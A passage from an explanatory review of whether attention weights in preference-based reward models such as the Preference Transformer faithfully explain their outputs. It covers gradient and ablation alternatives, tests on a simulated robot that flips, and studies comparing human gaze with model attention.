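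The second premise is that weights should match other measures of importance. This is harder to dismiss, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not try to. Jain and Wallace warn that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth. They also admit that Kendall's tau counts the order of the many words that hardly matter, so noise among these could hide good agreement about the top few. But noise alone would not explain why gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, or why attention agreed well with both when the encoder was simple.

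The third question is whether the explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if plausibility is enough, uniqueness is irrelevant and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If the aim is one true account of how the model reached its output, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversarial attention distributions are a reason for caution. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A preference researcher needs a faithful explanation, because an attention peak at a flip looks right whether or not the predictor or the judge relied on the flip.

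Bastings and Filippova thought that researchers in this dispute had failed to ask why they should use attention to find out which inputs matter to an output, when other methods were built for that purpose. Those methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way, after the encoder has mixed the inputs. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

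The plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the input contributed to this particular output. For example, the score for a recording might be very sensitive to the robot's tilt at a step where the robot is perfectly upright. The tilt is zero at that step, so its estimated contribution is also zero.

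The alternatives to attention also have flaws, and Bastings and Filippova do not claim they are reliable. Some produce unintuitive results or violate reasonable axioms. Deleting an input can leave the model with something unlike any training example, so the output may change because what remains is unusual, not because the deleted input mattered. Giving each input an importance score also reveals little about how inputs work together. These flaws are good reasons to check the alternatives as well, but they are not reasons to prefer attention. Plotting attention for a preference predictor is justified only if there is something special about how that predictor uses its attention weights.

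### From 2020 to 2026

One response to the dispute was to train the models differently. Attention may mislead because each word's summary retains too little information about that word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds training objectives that keep the summaries closer to their words. On a newsgroup dataset, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's score by 14 points and lowered the score of a model trained with one of these objectives by 66 points, although the two performed about equally well before shuffling. The effect was much smaller on most of the other datasets. The same idea could work for recordings, for example by training each summary to predict the state at its own step.

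Whether attention explains a model's output also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training adversaries worked for classification, but did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to Bastings and Filippova, Vashishth and colleagues had argued that attention is much less important in models that process a single text than in models that relate two. Making the weights equal seriously damages machine translation, while randomizing them barely affects text classification. The Preference Transformer computes its weights for each of two recordings separately and compares only the final scores, so in this respect it is more like a text classifier than a model that relates two texts.

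*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at attention maps to removing or altering attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights. Kadem and Zheng recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. They also explain that a null result can mislead, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, although removing both would change a lot. The same caution applies to Serrano and Smith's erasures and to any recording in which several steps show the same fall.

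In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly altered the attention weights of four language models by adding a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. They hypothesized that such tokens help a model retain earlier context. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. Two models showed no significant benefit, and one seemed to get worse, though that result rests on two random seeds. In the fourth, a small gain at short distances and a small loss at long ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through what their internal states contain, not the amount of attention they receive.

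That conclusion fits the older results, but the evidence for it is limited. The paper confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. More attention to "of" and "the" also need not help a model, even if its weights are a good guide to what it uses. The paper also says that the rate at which attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact, but the results seem to contradict this. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had faded by 82%, 90% and 92% in three of the models, which ranked the right name first in 84%, 58.5% and 10% of trials respectively. Less fading went with better retrieval, although three models of different sizes cannot show much either way.

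A clearer mismatch comes from number theory. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1. Rank is a measure of how rich the curve's rational solutions are. The model takes a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve and is right about 99% of the time.

To find out which positions in the sequence influence the output, Konda used activation patching. This runs the model on a curve of rank 1, but copies in the internal state at one position from a run on a curve of rank 0. The effect of that position is the fraction of the gap between the two outputs that the copy closes. Konda averaged it over 200 pairs of curves and compared it with the attention of one head in the first layer:

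| Position | Effect of patching | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The most influential position gets almost no attention, and the position with the most attention is not among the ten most influential. The weights do favour the right kind of position, though. The numbers at prime positions largely determine the others, and across 50 trained versions of the model, 198 of 200 first-layer heads favoured prime positions. In a recording of a maze run, the equivalent would be an attention curve that correctly favours the end of the run but peaks at the wrong step.

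The comparison has some weaknesses. Equal attention to 128 positions would be about 0.008 each, so a value below 0.01 is not necessarily below average. The attention values come from one of the model's eight heads, and another head may give position 31 more attention. All the patching effects are also small, presumably because different positions carry overlapping information. Still, the model is small and has only two layers, so a position's attention weight can fail to match its influence on the output even in a shallow model.

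Attention seems to explain a model's output less well in deeper models. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast simulated time series in which each variable depends on a few known past values, then tried to recover these dependencies from the trained models. The attention weights revealed little about the dependencies in four-layer models. They were much more accurate in one-layer models, where they also agreed better with a gradient-based method. On the nonlinear and long-range series, the gradient-based method showed that the deeper models had learned the dependencies better, even though their attention weights did not show them.

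This result is encouraging for small predictors. It concerns more than the first link, because the researchers compared the weights with the process that generated the data. But forecasting provides much richer training data than preferences do, because every variable has a numerical target at every time step, while a judge gives one verdict on a pair of recordings. The transformers also learned false dependencies when a hidden variable influenced the series, and anything that only the video shows is a hidden variable for a preference predictor.

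### The same objections applied to an average of rewards

The final stage of the Preference Transformer only averages single numbers, so several of the experiments above reduce to arithmetic. In Serrano and Smith's test, erasing step t and rescaling the other weights lowers the score by

w(t) · (r(t) − S) / (1 − w(t))

where w(t) is the weight, r(t) the reward and S the original score. A negative result means that the score rises. A high weight therefore matters only if the reward at that step differs from the weighted average. In the earlier example, the flip at step 60 has a weight of 17% and a reward of 0, and the score is 0.16. The formula gives −0.03, which is the rise from 0.16 to 0.19 found before.

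Serrano and Smith's better rankings also have a simple form here. When the other weights rescale, the gradient of the score with respect to a weight is proportional to r(t) − S. Multiplying by the weight gives w(t)·(r(t) − S), the same quantity that stays fixed when a constant is added to every reward. A researcher can plot it without extra computation, and it is a better guide to the final average than the weight curve.

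For example, suppose the rival robot has a score of 0.5, so the predictor favours the rival. Reversing this requires erasing both the flip and 21 of the 40 steps that the robot spends on its back, each of which has a reward of −1. All steps other than the flip have the same weight, so we cannot tell from the weight curve which of them to remove, but we can tell from the rewards.

The poor match with gradients needs more care. If we hold the weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, the gradient of the score with respect to r(t) is exactly w(t). Attention is then a perfect measure of how sensitive the score is to each reward. But a researcher wants to know about the robot's state x(t), and with a causal encoder this state can affect the reward at step t and all later rewards. The gradient with respect to x(t) is

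w(t)·∂r(t)/∂x(t) + w(t+1)·∂r(t+1)/∂x(t) + … + w(H)·∂r(H)/∂x(t)

Suppose a small change in the robot's posture at step 60 shifts the reward there and at each of the 40 later steps by the same amount. Step 60 has a weight of 17% and the later steps have a combined weight of about 34%, so the score is about three times as sensitive to the posture at step 60 as that step's weight suggests. If the change affects only the later rewards, the weight at step 60 does not reflect its effect on the score. The objection that encoders mix their inputs therefore applies to the Preference Transformer, except that information can flow only forwards, from earlier steps into later summaries.

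The objection from alternative weights is stronger here than it was for the text models, because new weights need to preserve only a single number. Shuffling the weights can also have little effect even when there is a large spike. For example, if the 17% weight on the flip moves to a random step, the score becomes 0.32 if that step comes before the flip and about 0 if it comes after. Against a rival with a score of 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the flipping robot changes from 30% to 34% or 27%, respectively.

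There is a design that escapes both objections, at least in principle. Suppose that the reward and the raw attention number at each step depend only on the state and action at that step. Nothing mixes the steps before the average, so the model resembles the simple encoders on which attention did well in 2019. Scores can also determine the weights. Take three segments, one with the robot upright throughout, one with it on its back throughout, and one with half of each, and treat all upright steps as alike and all fallen steps as alike. The fallen steps' share of the weight in the mixed segment is

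(S(upright) − S(mixed)) / (S(upright) − S(fallen))

If the upright, mixed and fallen segments score 1, −0.6 and −1, the fallen steps' share of the weight in the mixed segment is 1.6/2, or 80%. That segment has as many upright steps as fallen ones, so each fallen step must have four times the weight of an upright one. Choices can determine only the differences between scores, and the formula uses only those differences. The formula works because each kind of step has the same reward and raw attention number in every segment, which is not true of the Preference Transformer.

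The design that makes these weights unique also leaves the predictor without memory, which learned weights cannot supply, so it cannot learn that a second somersault is worth more than the first or that a robot has wandered. The weights would also be unique only within this family of models, so they may still misdescribe a judge who does not average in this way.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests could be applied to preference predictors with few changes. A researcher could train the Preference Transformer with equal weights and compare its accuracy on held-out choices with the original model's, a comparison Kim and colleagues did not report. Training an adversary on the same choices, while pushing its weights away from the original ones, would show whether a network of this size can learn the alternative weights that are mathematically possible. The learned weights could also guide a reward model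 that processes each step separately, with equal weights and the adversary's weights as controls. If only the learned weights improved its predictions, that would be decent evidence that they mark steps whose own content helps predict the choice.

None of these tests alters the recordings, so they cannot show how the score would change if the flip were missing from the input.

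## Removing moments from what the predictor sees

In ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises part of a recording, runs the trained predictor again and measures how much the score changes. If the weight curve is faithful, removing the steps with the highest weights should change the score more than removing other steps. Serrano and Smith used the same logic in their erasures on text, but steps are harder to remove from a robot's movements because each one follows physically from the last. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested their weights this way.

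### Five ways to remove a moment

Deleting the flip at step 60 leaves a 99-step segment in which the robot jumps from its posture at step 59 to its posture at step 61. The change in score measures how the predictor responds to this shortened recording. The jump is small when one step is deleted, but deleting ten steps takes the robot from walking to lying on its back between one step and the next. Deletion also shifts every later step to an earlier position, which may affect a predictor trained only on 100-step segments. If the score is a sum of rewards instead of an average, it changes with the length of the segment even when the deleted steps were unremarkable.

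Freezing the preceding frame, so that a copy of step 59 replaces step 60, keeps the sequence the same length and measures what step 60 adds to the information already there at step 59. But a simulated robot's state usually includes speeds as well as positions, so a longer freeze describes legs that keep moving while their positions stay fixed.

Substituting ordinary walking from another recording avoids this problem, because the substitute is real movement. The method measures the difference between the event and typical behaviour, which is close to what we want to know about a flip. But the result depends on which stretch of walking the researcher picks, and the substitute will rarely fit the frames on either side.

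A researcher can also leave the recording unchanged and set the attention to step 60 to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one. This measures how much the model depends on attending to that step. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) applies this method to transformers that trace a path through a network of points and should abort after an invalid move. After such a move, one attention head gave the previous point 58% of its attention, compared with 17% after a valid move. Blocking this attention cut the probability of aborting from 0.99 to 0.09, so in this case a high weight did mark something the model needed.

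In the Preference Transformer, masking step 60 only in the final average produces the small change calculated earlier, from 0.16 to 0.19. The change is small because the summaries of steps 61 to 100 can still include information about the flip. Masking step 60 in the causal stage too would prevent those summaries from using it, though the later frames would still show a robot on its back.

Retraining means removing the moment from every training recording and fitting a new predictor, so that edited recordings no longer differ from the training data. But this measures whether the choices are predictable without the moment, not whether the original predictor used it. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) gives an example with simulated people who repeatedly choose among four options with drifting payoffs. In one condition, they based their choices only on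 the payoffs they had received, apart from some random choices. A language model fine-tuned on their choices and payoffs had an average penalty of 0.39. The same model fine-tuned on the choices alone had a penalty of 0.48, compared with 1.39 for guessing. A predictor retrained without flips could similarly learn to predict the judges' choices from robots that are already on their backs.

### Impossible recordings

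Suppose we replace steps 56 to 65 with walking. The robot is still on its back at step 66, so in the edited segment it turns over in a single step, faster than any robot in the training data. The new flip may affect the predictor's score as the old one did, or more strongly. A small change in score could then mean that the two flips had similar effects, and a large change could mean that the predictor had never been trained on anything like the edited segment.

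Editing one reading at a time causes a similar problem within a single frame. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ignoring the causal links between a state's features makes an invalid state more likely and the estimate of importance less accurate. In their irrigation example, humidity affects crop weight, so an edit to humidity should also change crop weight. They calculate that change using a causal graph supplied in advance and equations learned from data. Edits to a robot's posture would need the same treatment, because a robot cannot be upright with its body at floor height.

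With a simulator, there is a more direct solution. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, wanted to find the time steps that decide whether an agent wins a game. Changing a recorded action would have invalidated everything after it, so they replayed the game up to the critical stretch, made the agent act randomly through it, and then let the agent play on to the end. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use a version of the resulting fidelity score in which higher is better:

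log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the change in the outcome, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the game. A stretch that covers a tenth of the game and changes the outcome by half the maximum gets a score of 1.6. A stretch four times as long with the same effect gets a score of 0.2.

The same method would work for a preference predictor. A researcher could restart the simulated robot at step 55, steer it so that it stays upright, and record it to step 100. Every frame would then be physically possible. But all the later steps would differ too, so the change in score would measure the combined effect of the fall and everything after it. Separating the two requires a recording in which the robot flips and then gets up.

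Guo and colleagues also tested attention by training a recurrent network with attention over time steps to predict the winner in three games. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the network was right 98.3% to 99.9% of the time. Even so, its attention weights were not consistently better than gradients at identifying critical steps. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made the agent act randomly at the 30 steps that a method most often marked as critical. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 25 percentage points when attention chose the steps, compared with 65 when their own method did. In the other two games, attention did almost as well as their method (34 points against 35, and 41 against 43).

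Those experiments measure what matters to the game, so a poor result could come from the predictor or from its weights. Another test in the supplement examines only the predictor. It keeps the 10, 20 or 30 steps with the highest weights, sets everything else to zero and measures how much probability the network still gives to the right winner. Attention again failed to beat the alternatives consistently. Guo and colleagues argue that these inputs need not be physically realistic, because the test is only about the predictor. That argument seems insufficient, because a network trained on complete games may respond to a game that is mostly zeros in ways that have little to do with how it handles real games.

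### When many steps show the same thing

The other main problem is redundancy. Suppose a predictor subtracts 2 from the score if any step shows a robot that has flipped over, and the flip and its aftermath fill 41 steps. Removing up to 40 of them leaves the score unchanged, while removing all 41 raises it by 2. A researcher who removed one step at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

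Testing the steps that remain helps with this. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both tests: removing the critical steps should change the result a lot, and removing the others should change it little. In the example, removing any single frame has no effect, but one fallen frame is enough to keep the penalty.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, build both tests into training. One network predicts an agent's total reward from a video. Another gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying each frame by its number hides the unimportant ones. The second network is trained to keep few frames, and to choose them so that the kept frames are enough to predict the reward and the hidden frames are not. The researchers hand-labelled the critical frames in a grid world where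 the agent must open doors, fetch a key and unlock a room. When the network was trained only to make the kept frames sufficient, it marked every frame as critical and its F1 score was 69%. With all three requirements, the score was 80%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a video with missing frames has no true reward to compare with the prediction, so they rely on the reward predictor to generalise. They also avoid using attention weights, which do not necessarily correspond to the input frames.

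*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to replace as many of an agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping its total reward the same, and treats the steps left alone as critical. Across ten games, the reward changed by 5% on average and by 15% at most. Randomising many steps together handles redundancy better than removing them one by one, but the researchers note that it can miss good and bad steps that cancel out. Likewise, removing a stretch of a recording that contains both a well-judged turn and a stumble may leave the score unchanged even though the predictor relies on both.

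### Learned state weights and imitation agents

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, come closest to an ablation of weights learned from preferences. Their predictor turns each state s into a list of numbers, from which it computes a weight w(s) and a value v(s). The score of a clip is

S = w(s(1))·v(s(1)) + … + w(s(H))·v(s(H))

and each product R(s) = w(s)·v(s) is the reward for that state. These weights are not attention weights as defined earlier. They can be negative and need not sum to one, so Zhang and Kashima measure importance by the absolute value. The model also has no memory, so a large weight at step 60 belongs to that step's state alone.

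The predictor learns from choices in the usual way, with two extra penalties on the weights. One is proportional to their absolute values and pushes most of them towards zero, on the assumption that only a few states determine a preference. The other is proportional to the squared difference between neighbouring weights, because important events usually last several steps. Zhang and Kashima had to introduce both gradually, because the penalties drove almost all the weights to zero when applied at full strength from the start. After training, the middle half of the weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1 on every dataset. The method assumes this sparsity, so it isn't evidence that judges react to only a few moments. The choices also don't determine the split between weight and value, because halving w(s) and doubling v(s) gives the same reward.

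The experiments used 17 datasets covering nine Atari games and four simulated robots, with recordings of medium and expert skill for each robot. Each dataset supplied 5,000 pairs of 60-step clips. A script labeled the pairs by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true rewards, so no person judged any of them. Agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well as agents trained with the equal-weight method of Christiano and colleagues, with a higher average on ten of the 17 datasets (the paper's text gives nine).

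Zhang and Kashima examined 60 clips from BeamRider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy spacecraft. They took the state with the largest absolute weight in each clip and sorted these states into categories by eye. About 75% looked critical to them, such as those showing enemies approaching or being destroyed. The largest category, at 25%, was the destruction of the player's own ship. In the states that did not look critical, the ship was flying or firing in empty space, or the screen was flickering. They suggest that flickering gets high weights because it accompanies explosions. They also found that the weights marked events late, for example when the count of remaining lives dropped instead of when the missile hit.

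This inspection has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, including no count of how many random frames would have looked critical. The most common event among the highest weights, losing a ship, may also have had no direct effect on the scripted judge's choices. The true reward in Atari datasets is normally the change in the game's score, and losing a ship in BeamRider doesn't lower the score. The predictor presumably learned that few points follow an explosion.

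The quantitative test measures how well an imitation agent learns without the highly weighted states. An imitation agent learns to copy an expert's action in each state and needs no rewards. Zhang and Kashima removed the 10% of state–action pairs with the largest weights from the expert recordings and trained an imitation agent on the rest, then repeated this with larger fractions, up to 40%. They did this only for the four robots because the Atari data contained no expert demonstrations.

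Removing pairs at random had no effect on three of the robots, even when 40% were removed, and lowered the performance of the fourth, the ant, by about 10%. Removing pairs by weight hurt all four, and for three of them the drop was already large when 10% were removed. Removing pairs by the absolute value of the learned reward generally did less damage. The paper is inconsistent about the details of this last method. According to the text, it had little effect on the HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots, but one caption lists them as the only two where it beat random removal.

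Random removal is a weak control because it leaves some examples of every kind of state, while removal by weight can take out nearly all examples of one kind. Removal by reward is a fairer comparison because it also targets particular kinds of state. The weights therefore seem to pick out states that an imitator needs.

In this predictor, deleting a state from the sum lowers the score by exactly R(s). If the rewards and weights came from the same model, ranking states by absolute reward therefore gives the correct order of model dependence under deletion. The weights did better than absolute reward on the imitation test, so that test must measure something other than model dependence.

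The drop in performance also doesn't show what the judge relied on, because the imitation agent never receives the judge's choices. An imitator may badly need the steps in which a walking robot regains its balance, while the judge notices only that it stayed up. Zhang and Kashima restrict the test to expert demonstrations because removing mistakes might improve an imitator. Experts rarely make such mistakes, so the test can't assess failures such as a flip.

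### Removing the exchange between steps

Researchers can also remove part of the model instead of part of the recording. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a preference predictor to guide a real robot arm that plugs in Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. A human operator took over when the robot went wrong. The researchers treated each ten-step stretch of the operator's actions as preferred to what the robot would have done from the same starting point. Their predictor scores each of the ten actions separately, using the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and averages the scores with equal weight.

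Over 50 trials of each task, the guided robot succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 69% without guidance. When Tang and colleagues added temporal self-attention, which combines information across the ten actions before scoring, success fell to 77%. They suspect the attention allowed the predictor to recognise a human style of control. The preferred actions in every training pair were the human ones, so style would predict the label perfectly even though it doesn't make an action better.

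They call this a hypothesis because the experiment compared success rates and did not examine the cause. If it is right, attention over time made it easier for the predictor to rely on something unrelated to the task. That is a reason for caution about the Preference Transformer, which also mixes information between steps. However, ten steps last a third of a second at this robot's control rate, so memory could contribute little, whereas a reward for a double backflip needs memory. The experiment also didn't remove moments from any recording, so it doesn't show whether a peak in attention would have been faithful.

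### A test on the flipped robot

For the robot that flips at step 60, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the recordings and the rules for replacement before looking at any scores.
2. In each recording, find the ten-step stretches with the most and the least attention weight, and pick 20 more at random.
3. Replace each stretch with walking from several other recordings, using those that best fit the frames on either side.
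4. Run the predictor again, letting it recompute all its weights and rewards, and record the change in score.
5. Repeat this with predictors trained from different seeds.

Whole stretches are better than scattered steps, because ten scattered replacements can create 20 bad joins and a single stretch creates at most two.

In an invented example, steps 56 to 65 have a weight of 4% each, and the other 90 steps share the remaining 60% equally. Two predictors both use these weights. The posture predictor gives a reward of 1 to an upright robot, 0 at the flip and −1 to a robot on its back. The ending predictor gives 0 for the first 90 steps and then 10 per step if the robot is upright or −10 if it is on its back. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weights stay fixed after the replacement.

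| Steps replaced with walking | Total weight | Change in score, posture predictor | Change in score, ending predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56–65 | 40% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 6.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 6.7% | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Random stretch, on average | 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

For the posture predictor, replacing the peak changes the score nearly five times as much as replacing a random stretch. Against a rival with a score of 0.5, it raises the predicted chance that the judge prefers the flipping robot from 40% to 51%, enough to reverse the predicted choice. The peak is therefore a good guide to what this predictor relies on. It is useless as a guide to the ending predictor, because replacing it has no effect and the score depends entirely on the last ten steps, which have a sixth of the weight. Replacing one low-weight stretch also gives a different result from replacing the other, so testing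 only one would be a mistake.

The comparison with random stretches is essential. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues improved agents by resuming their training from steps that an explanation method had marked as critical. On four simulated robots, resuming from random steps produced 86% to 94% as much improvement. On a driving task it produced only 21% as much, so the choice of steps clearly mattered there.

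As a further control, the researcher can replace walking with other walking that fits equally badly, which shows how much the joins alone change the score. If the peaks tend to fall at the same point in every recording, the researcher should also replace that stretch in recordings where nothing happens there, for the same reason that *AttnSR* includes a control based on position alone. It also helps, because of redundancy, to replace larger shares of the recording and to try the reverse test, which keeps the peak and replaces everything else.

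### A faithful weight and the judge

Passing all these tests shows only that the weights describe the predictor. Xie measured how much a predictor can differ from the process behind the choices. When the simulated people chose only by their payoffs, the fine-tuned language model had a penalty of 0.39, close to the 0.36 of the formula that had generated the choices. Xie then gave both the payoffs of a different simulated person, leaving the record of choices unchanged. The formula's penalty rose by 2.07, but the language model's rose by only 0.19. A researcher with only the language model might have wrongly concluded that payoffs hardly mattered to these people.

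Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a more realistic response either. A simple learning rule predicted the choices less well than the language model, with a penalty of 0.56, but its probabilities changed more like the true ones when the payoffs were swapped. In another task, with payoffs spread over a grid, the language model did better on both measures.

A preference predictor could likewise match a judge's choices even if its output barely changes when the flip that decided them is removed. Its output could also change a lot when something the judge ignored is removed. In the earlier example of robots that always stall in a corner before they flip, an ablation could correctly confirm that the predictor relies on the stall, where its attention peaks, even though the judge reacted to the flip.

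## Where judges look, and whether models attend to the same places

Ablation can show which moments a predictor relies on, but finding out which moments judges relied on requires data from the judges themselves. Eye tracking is an obvious source, because a camera can record where people look without interrupting them. It measures fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one place. If judges repeatedly fixated on the events that a predictor weighted heavily, the weights would be stronger evidence of the judges' reasons. Kim and colleagues cited gaze research to support weighting moments unevenly, but the studies closest to testing whether gaze and model weights match concern images, animations, text and video games.

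### Gaze during a comparison

For *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (2026), Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people comparing AI-generated images. Each person made 60 comparisons from a pool of 150 pairs. The two images appeared side by side with their text prompt. Participants received no criteria and had no time limit, and they took 11 seconds on average.

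For most of that time, participants divided their gaze about equally between the two images. In the last second before they pressed a key, their gaze drifted towards the image they were about to choose, and at the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this drift the gaze cascade. The image a participant looked at last predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, and adding all the other gaze measurements did not improve the prediction. Those other measurements alone predicted 68% of choices.

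Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. That may be right, but measurements such as total viewing time seem to include the final second. On average, participants looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If participants look only at the two images during the final second, and the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80%, that second alone produces a difference of 0.3 seconds. The cascade could therefore account for the whole difference.

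Participants also switched their gaze between the images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times per second) than when they were confident (0.31). The number of switches identified confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Switch counts could therefore supplement the response times that Xing suggests recording. But the analysis did not divide the images into smaller regions, so it can't show whether a participant rejected an image for a misshapen hand or for its colours.

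*Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (Knopp, Auras and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment that is closer to judging robots. Nine people each watched 643 pairs of walking figures, shown side by side for 3.5 seconds per pair. One figure replayed a real person's recorded movements, and the other followed a model of human movement. After each pair, they chose the figure that had moved more naturally.

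For all nine participants, gaze predicted which figure they chose better than it predicted which figure was real, and it did not measurably predict whether they were right. This is encouraging for research on judges, because a preference predictor is supposed to learn what judges think, including their mistakes. The best predictor of the choice was again the figure they had looked at last. Viewing time helped predict the choice for only four of the nine.

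Knopp and colleagues also measured how much people looked at the upper body compared with the lower body, but this did not help predict their choices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the measurement seems to pool both figures. Someone who judged entirely by the legs would look at both pairs and get the same ratio whichever figure they chose. None of the measurements concerned particular moments, and since a walk repeats the same movements, there may not have been a decisive one.

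The meaning of the last look is unclear. Knopp and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Shimojo and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. People's bias towards looking at the face they chose was stronger when the faces were similarly attractive, and Shimojo's group suggested that looking helps to form the preference. Krajbich and colleagues built a similar assumption into a model of food choices, in which evidence for an option builds up faster while the person looks at it. With the walking figures, the link between last look and choice was stronger on harder pairs for three participants but not for two, and the results for the other four were too uncertain to classify. In the image study, the cascade did not differ significantly with confidence.

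### Readers and language models

For text, researchers have compared gaze with attention weights directly. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they read chatbot responses to 360 prompts. Participants read two responses to a prompt one after the other, rated each, and chose between them. At most three people read any given text. The researchers measured how much attention each word received inside various language models, and correlated this with how long and how often readers looked at the word.

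The correlations depended on the layer. In BERT and similar models, which process a text in both directions, the correlations were highest in the first layer. In most models that generate text, they were low in the early layers and highest in the middle and upper ones. For their main comparisons, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the layer of each model that best matched the readers.

Chance should inflate these best matches only slightly, because each one averages over many responses. The bigger problem is that a close match in one layer does not show that the model's output depends on that layer's weights. A researcher without gaze data also wouldn't know which layer to plot. Zhao and colleagues had a similar choice among three kinds of attention curve. The Preference Transformer has a single final set of weights, so a gaze study of that model could avoid the problem by testing only those.

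Word length could also account for some of the correlation between reading time and attention. In this dataset, it had correlations of 0.39 to 0.46 with the three reading measures. Long words also tend to get more attention from language models, because the models split many of them into several pieces and the researchers added up the attention that the pieces received. If word length had a correlation of 0.43 with reading time and, to take an invented figure, 0.5 with attention, then reading time and attention would have a correlation of about 0.2 even if nothing else connected them. Motion could have the same effect in a recording of a robot, since a sudden movement attracts the eye and may also receive more attention weight.

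The study found no sign that training on preferences makes a model's attention more like that of people who are judging. A reward model (a preference predictor for chatbot responses) built on Llama 3.1 generally matched readers less well than the original pretrained Llama 3.1 did. This is a poor test, though, because the underlying network stayed fixed while the reward model learned to predict preferences. That training cannot have changed the attention weights, so the difference must have another source, perhaps the version of the network the reward model started with. The labels for preferred and rejected responses also came from the original dataset rather than from the 24 readers.

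### Players and game-playing agents

Video games are more like recordings of robots, although players act while judges only watch. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) contains 117 hours of people playing 20 Atari games, with their eye movements. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Guo, Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group behind *EDGE*, used this dataset to compare human gaze with what trained agents relied on in six games. They blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's internal state changed, so their maps of what the agent relied on come from a kind of ablation, not from attention weights.

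Because agents and people reach different situations in a game, the researchers trained a separate network to predict where a person would look on the agent's screen. The correlation between the agents' maps and this predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before the agents were trained to 0.320 afterward. More than half of the final correlation was already present before training, presumably because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous objects, which also attract human eyes.

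Some of the similarity did come from learning. During training, the agents' scores rose with their similarity to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.813, compared with 0.404 for similarity to a map of motion on the screen. The value of 0.320 is also not as low as it looks, because the network that predicted human gaze correlated at only 0.562 with real gaze.

However, agents trained from different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other, even though they matched people only modestly. Close agreement between training runs therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with a human judge.

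Agents with human-like attention did not always make human-like decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention maps were more like human gaze just before the agents lost a life than at ordinary moments. In one example, the agent attended to Pac-Man and the nearby ghost, much as a person would, and then ran into the ghost.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to inferring what people used from their choices. They trained a network to find a small part of the screen from which another network could predict the player's next action. They then compared the selected areas with gaze, which was again predicted by a network trained on the players' eye movements. Areas learned from human play contained 3.26 times as much predicted gaze as random areas of the same size, compared with 2.49 times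 for areas learned from agents' play.

With 16% of the screen's features visible, a network predicted the players' actions significantly better from the learned areas than from the areas where people were predicted to look. This is partly because the learned areas were optimised for this task. In the racing game Enduro, predicted gaze fell on the distant road and sometimes on oncoming cars. The learned areas also included the player's own car, which a player can follow from the corner of the eye or remember.

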